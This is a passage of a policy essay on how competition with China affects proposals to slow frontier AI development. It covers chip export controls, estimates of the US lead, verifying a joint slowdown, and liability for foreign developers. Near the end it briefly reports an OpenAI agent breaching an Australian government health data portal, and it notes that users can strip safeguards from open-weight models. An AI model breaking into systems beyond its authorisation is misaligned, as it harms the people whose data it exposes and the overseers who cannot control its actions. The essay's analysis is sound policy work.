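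A fine for breaking such a limit would work like d in the two-company game. If racing cost each company more than 1 in expected fines, both would slow down. Unlike damages, the fine would not depend on anyone being hurt, but the regulator would need a limit it could measure.

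## How competition with China enters the argument

An American statute could slow every frontier developer in the United States at once, but it would not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other company in China. Some opponents of a slowdown consider this decisive. Trump said in September that the US was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. Sacks has called the US "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that worries about AI risk. Bessent, the treasury secretary, was milder in November, saying that the two countries should show that they can combine competition with responsible leadership, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian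 state agency Sputnik.

### The race argument and Amodei's reply

The argument is strongest for someone who believes Amodei's forecasts. If AI will soon be able to attack whole economies or speed up weapons research, the first country to build such AI may gain an advantage that others cannot undo. An American delay could give China that advantage. Chinese companies would still build the same systems, largely beyond the influence of American courts, auditors and voters, so the delay would not remove the danger.

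Sacks's version of the China argument is hard to reconcile with his advice to Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down voluntarily. He says the two companies have a duopoly, so a month's delay should set the US back about as much whether they choose it or a regulator imposes it. He could answer that the companies would speed up again as soon as China gained on them, while a regulator might not let them. That is a fair objection to a rigid law, but in making it he would concede that the US can tolerate some delay.

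Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead", in a passage quoted by Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his requests: sell China no advanced AI chips, crack down on smuggling, and prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Indian Express reports that he also backs limits on chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft.

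People on both sides have money at stake. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology companies have used the race with China to resist regulation since at least 2018, when Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind. Huang wants to sell more chips to China. Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he was shaping AI policy, although he says ethics officials approved. Amodei's requests would also help Anthropic, because cheap Chinese models compete with its own. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude to copy its abilities.

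### How far ahead the US is

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American scores. It also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks only. Barry did the same for a newer Chinese model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Caixin Global (2026) reports a figure from Stanford University's AI Index that measures the gap in scores rather than time.

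| Source | What it compares | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | General capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
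| Barry | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | The best American and Chinese models | Difference in scores | 2.7% |

Most Chinese companies release their best models openly, so the four-month figure suggests that China's lag in 2026 has been nearer the bottom of its historical range than the top. It does not show that the lag has nearly halved, because it covers a shorter period and compares open models with closed ones. Converting Stanford's 2.7% into months would require knowing how quickly scores were rising.

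The British figure combines results from two kinds of test, described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in software, the Chinese models were four or five months behind. On simulated company networks, where one attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, they were about seven months behind. The Institute gives the second result less weight because the test used few networks and these had no active defenders. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

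Epoch AI dates models by their public release, which may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. This brings the estimated lead to about nine months, the top of Sacks's range.

### What the lead could buy

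Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. The table shows who would be ahead after such a delay if China kept its present pace.

| China's lag today | After a 12-month American delay | After a 24-month American delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | China ahead by 5 months | China ahead by 17 months |
| 9 months | China ahead by 3 months | China ahead by 15 months |
| 24 months, the most Anthropic hopes for | US ahead by 12 months | Level |

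Both delays are longer than the current American lead. A gentler slowdown could last longer but would gain no more time. At half speed, American developers would use up a nine-month lead in 18 months, leaving them nine months behind where they would otherwise have been.

Amodei's reply therefore works for pauses of weeks or months, like those companies have made so far, and for his waiting period of up to 90 days if it isn't repeated too often. To slow down for a year or more without falling behind, the US would need a larger lead over China, slower Chinese progress or an agreement that slows both countries.

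### Could the gap widen?

Anthropic claims that closing the routes by which China gets American chips and copies American models could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Estimates from the Institute for Progress, reported by ChinaTalk, allow a rough check. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Given how capabilities have grown with computing power, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, or training on the American models' outputs, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

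A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same number of months to the American lead, each adds a little over three. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Removing all of them would triple the American advantage and add about five months to the lead. Ending all distillation would add another 6.5 months. Together, these measures would extend the present seven-month lead to about 19 months, so Anthropic's range is plausible if both succeed completely.

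Defences against copying and limits on chip exports are unlikely to stop Chinese AI developers from making progress. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data harvested to copy its models by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. According to ChinaTalk, the defences also work less well for programming, because customers have to see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, even if the developer hides its reasoning. Chips already in China would also keep working for years.

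Timing is an even bigger problem. Anthropic describes a lead that the US might have by 2028, but the attack Amodei fears could come between March and September 2027. If his forecast is right, American developers would have to slow down before the US had that wider lead.

Qian doubts that any lead would be enough for the US to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the US should be first, nobody had a clear answer. China's gains in talent, electricity or data can always make a lead look smaller, although she argues that most of these matter little to frontier models as long as China lacks chips. If nobody sets the required lead in advance, the argument for getting ahead first can postpone a slowdown indefinitely.

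### Chip controls in late 2026

American policy has not followed Amodei's advice consistently. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records that a House committee chair released in November 2026 show the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Beijing had told its companies to hold off buying them to protect its own chip industry.

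Beijing's reluctance lends some support to Huang's view that selling China chips keeps its developers dependent on American technology. But if the United States believes every month counts, it should be wary of selling China the chips it most lacks. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites and The Decoder reports.

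Renting is China's largest source of foreign computing power. American rules have restricted exports of the best chips but have not stopped Chinese companies from renting them elsewhere. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this loophole. A week later it added seven companies from the region to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

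The rule's effect will depend on foreign governments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that enforcing limits on remote access would mean monitoring data centres in several countries. Enforcement abroad can be partly effective. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

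Members of both parties want to go further by adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the best chips or using them remotely. Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese components.

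### Would China slow down too?

The table of delays is based on the assumption that China keeps its speed, but part of that speed comes from following American companies. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, reuse methods that others have already proved, and buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months after it appears. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to learn from. Catching up is also easier than overtaking, because a developer that draws level no longer has anyone to follow.

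Suppose American developers halved their speed and China, with less to copy, slowed to three-quarters of its own. A nine-month lead would then last 36 months, instead of the 18 it would last if China kept its pace, and the US would gain 18 months for safety research. Nobody has measured how China would respond, and these speeds are invented, but they show why China's response matters more than the exact size of today's lead.

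The type of slowdown also affects how much of its lead over China the United States would lose. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to use up part of the lead, though probably not all of it. Delaying releases would probably preserve the lead because Chinese companies would not have the new models to copy, but it would not slow what American companies build internally. Amodei's speed limit is meant to slow that internal work, so it would use up more of the lead than delaying releases would.

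### How Beijing sees it

China has little reason to welcome a plan that aims to keep it behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Amodei's proposal was meant to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to shut China out of global AI governance. The accusation about technology is partly fair, because Amodei openly wants democracies to keep the largest possible lead and asks for cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". But his third step is an agreement with China, so he does not want to exclude it from governance altogether.

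In September, Chinese officials called the American accusations of distillation groundless, said Washington was applying a "double standard", and promised to retaliate against further measures. Jiang Tianjiao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told NDTV that China wants the US to remove export controls and trade blacklistings if it wants cooperation on AI.

Amodei's two aims therefore conflict. Dropping the chip controls might make an agreement possible, but it would shrink the lead the US would need if the agreement failed. If the US keeps the controls, China may refuse any limit that leaves it permanently second.

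Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These rules contain much of what Sacks fears from an approval process, including control over political content. But they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. A non-binding September 2025 framework from Chinese standards bodies lists loss of human control as a danger. Chinese officials thus recognise some of the risks that worry Amodei, but they have not accepted his remedy.

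### The dialogue announced in September 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit in Washington to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The two official texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are almost identical, and neither mentions a limit on development. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

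The governments planned their next exchange for November. Bessent said that month that the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release. By early December, neither government was known to have announced that the exchange had taken place.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, says that even an incident channel would require each government to first make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The US has no federal reporting requirement of this kind in force, and California's law may not cover an attack that injures nobody. Triolo thinks an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Such a break-in could plausibly cross borders, since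 Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit may have achieved nearly as much as current relations allow. China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid limits. A warning channel could still keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

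### Checking a joint limit

Some parts of an agreement to slow down would be fairly easy to verify. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and few companies make the chips or the machines that produce them. Inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they find in large data centres, and satellites could look for undeclared sites. Smuggled and rented chips would make the count less reliable, so Malaysia, Singapore and other countries with large data centres would have to open their records too.

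Verifying what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Companies could store copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data and settings used. An inspector could then rerun a short part of the training and check whether the result matched. But this shows only that the declared training happened as described, and a company could do other work at another site. The inspection also requires companies to show a foreign rival some of their most valuable secrets, unless the two sides can agree on equipment that reveals only the result.

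Amodei's waiting period would be harder still to verify. From the outside, using a model to help design its successor looks like any other programming work. Embedded evaluators might notice it at Anthropic, but China would have to admit similar observers to DeepSeek, and the US would have to accept that China needed the same assurance about American companies. Better algorithms can also improve a model without more chips. A stolen or undeclared model fits on a few hard drives, so it would be harder to find than the missiles inspectors counted during the Cold War.

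Governments can already test models published by companies in other countries. In July, American and British government testers assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Such tests cannot detect a model that a company has not released. At present, this gap would worry China more than the US, because American developers are the ones known to hold back their best models for months.

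An agreement covering only large data centres and published models could therefore be realistic sooner than one on recursive self-improvement. It would leave out the risk that most alarms Amodei, but it might give both sides experience in checking compliance.

### Does the argument count against liability?

Sacks applies the race argument to an approval process but not to lawsuits, although lawsuits also cost American developers money. By the relationship used above, a developer that lost 5% of its computing budget to damages, insurance and lawyers would fall behind by about a week. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues more generally that safety rules cost too little to decide the race. This seems right for ordinary claims, and it supports Sacks's defense of liability. It supports audits just as much, since they would also cost a small part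 of a frontier developer's budget.

If frontier developers responded to major lawsuits as medical-device makers did, by releasing fewer new products for years, the resulting delay could be many times longer than a seven-month lead over China. A judgment that bankrupted one of the leading companies could end that lead immediately.

So the objection gets stronger the more any law slows development. If the fear of damages slowed developers as much as Amodei wants, it would reduce the lead over China as much as a statute with the same effect. Liability that didn't reduce the lead could still make developers more careful with tests and releases, but it wouldn't provide the extra year. Product liability does have the advantage that it mainly discourages hasty releases, and holding back a release also denies Chinese developers something to copy.

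### Suing a developer abroad

Liability would put American companies at a disadvantage if their foreign competitors escaped it. A Chinese company that sells AI services to Americans does not escape it entirely, because a court can usually hear a claim against a foreign company that deliberately serves customers in its state. But the limits are strict. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over a British manufacturer whose machine had cut off a worker's fingers there, because the company had not aimed its business at the state.

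Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments, so a victim who wins in a US court has to rely for leverage on the company's property in the US or its wish to keep trading there. American homeowners began suing Taishan, a Chinese drywall maker, around 2009 over boards that gave off corrosive gas. The company at first ignored the suits. In 2014 a federal judge held it in contempt and barred it from doing business in the US, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million. The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to start a suit against foreign developers by requiring them to appoint a US agent who can accept legal papers. The European directive lets victims of a foreign company's product claim from its importer.

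A company that publishes an open-weight model from abroad may have no customers or property in the US. In the hospital case, the criminal might download a Chinese model and run it on his own computer. The developer would have sold him nothing, and courts generally require more than a publicly accessible website before they will hear a claim against its owner. The family could sue an American publisher, but even that publisher could not recall the copies. The UK AI Security Institute calls the risk of misuse from published models "persistent and irreversible", because users can remove the models' safeguards.

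An American company that offers the Chinese model to customers is easier for a court to reach than the developer because it has assets in the country, and the AI LEAD Act could make it pay in the developer's place. The company also chose to sell the service and could have added its own safeguards. But if a criminal runs the model himself, there is no such company to hold liable.

The competition argument therefore weakens both the case for relying on liability to prevent misuse and the case for an American slowdown. Either could stop the criminal from getting help from the newest American models, but he could still use an older foreign one. By the Institute's figures, he could get a Chinese model with similar hacking skills four to seven months after the American one. The hospital would have that long to fix the weaknesses such models can find.
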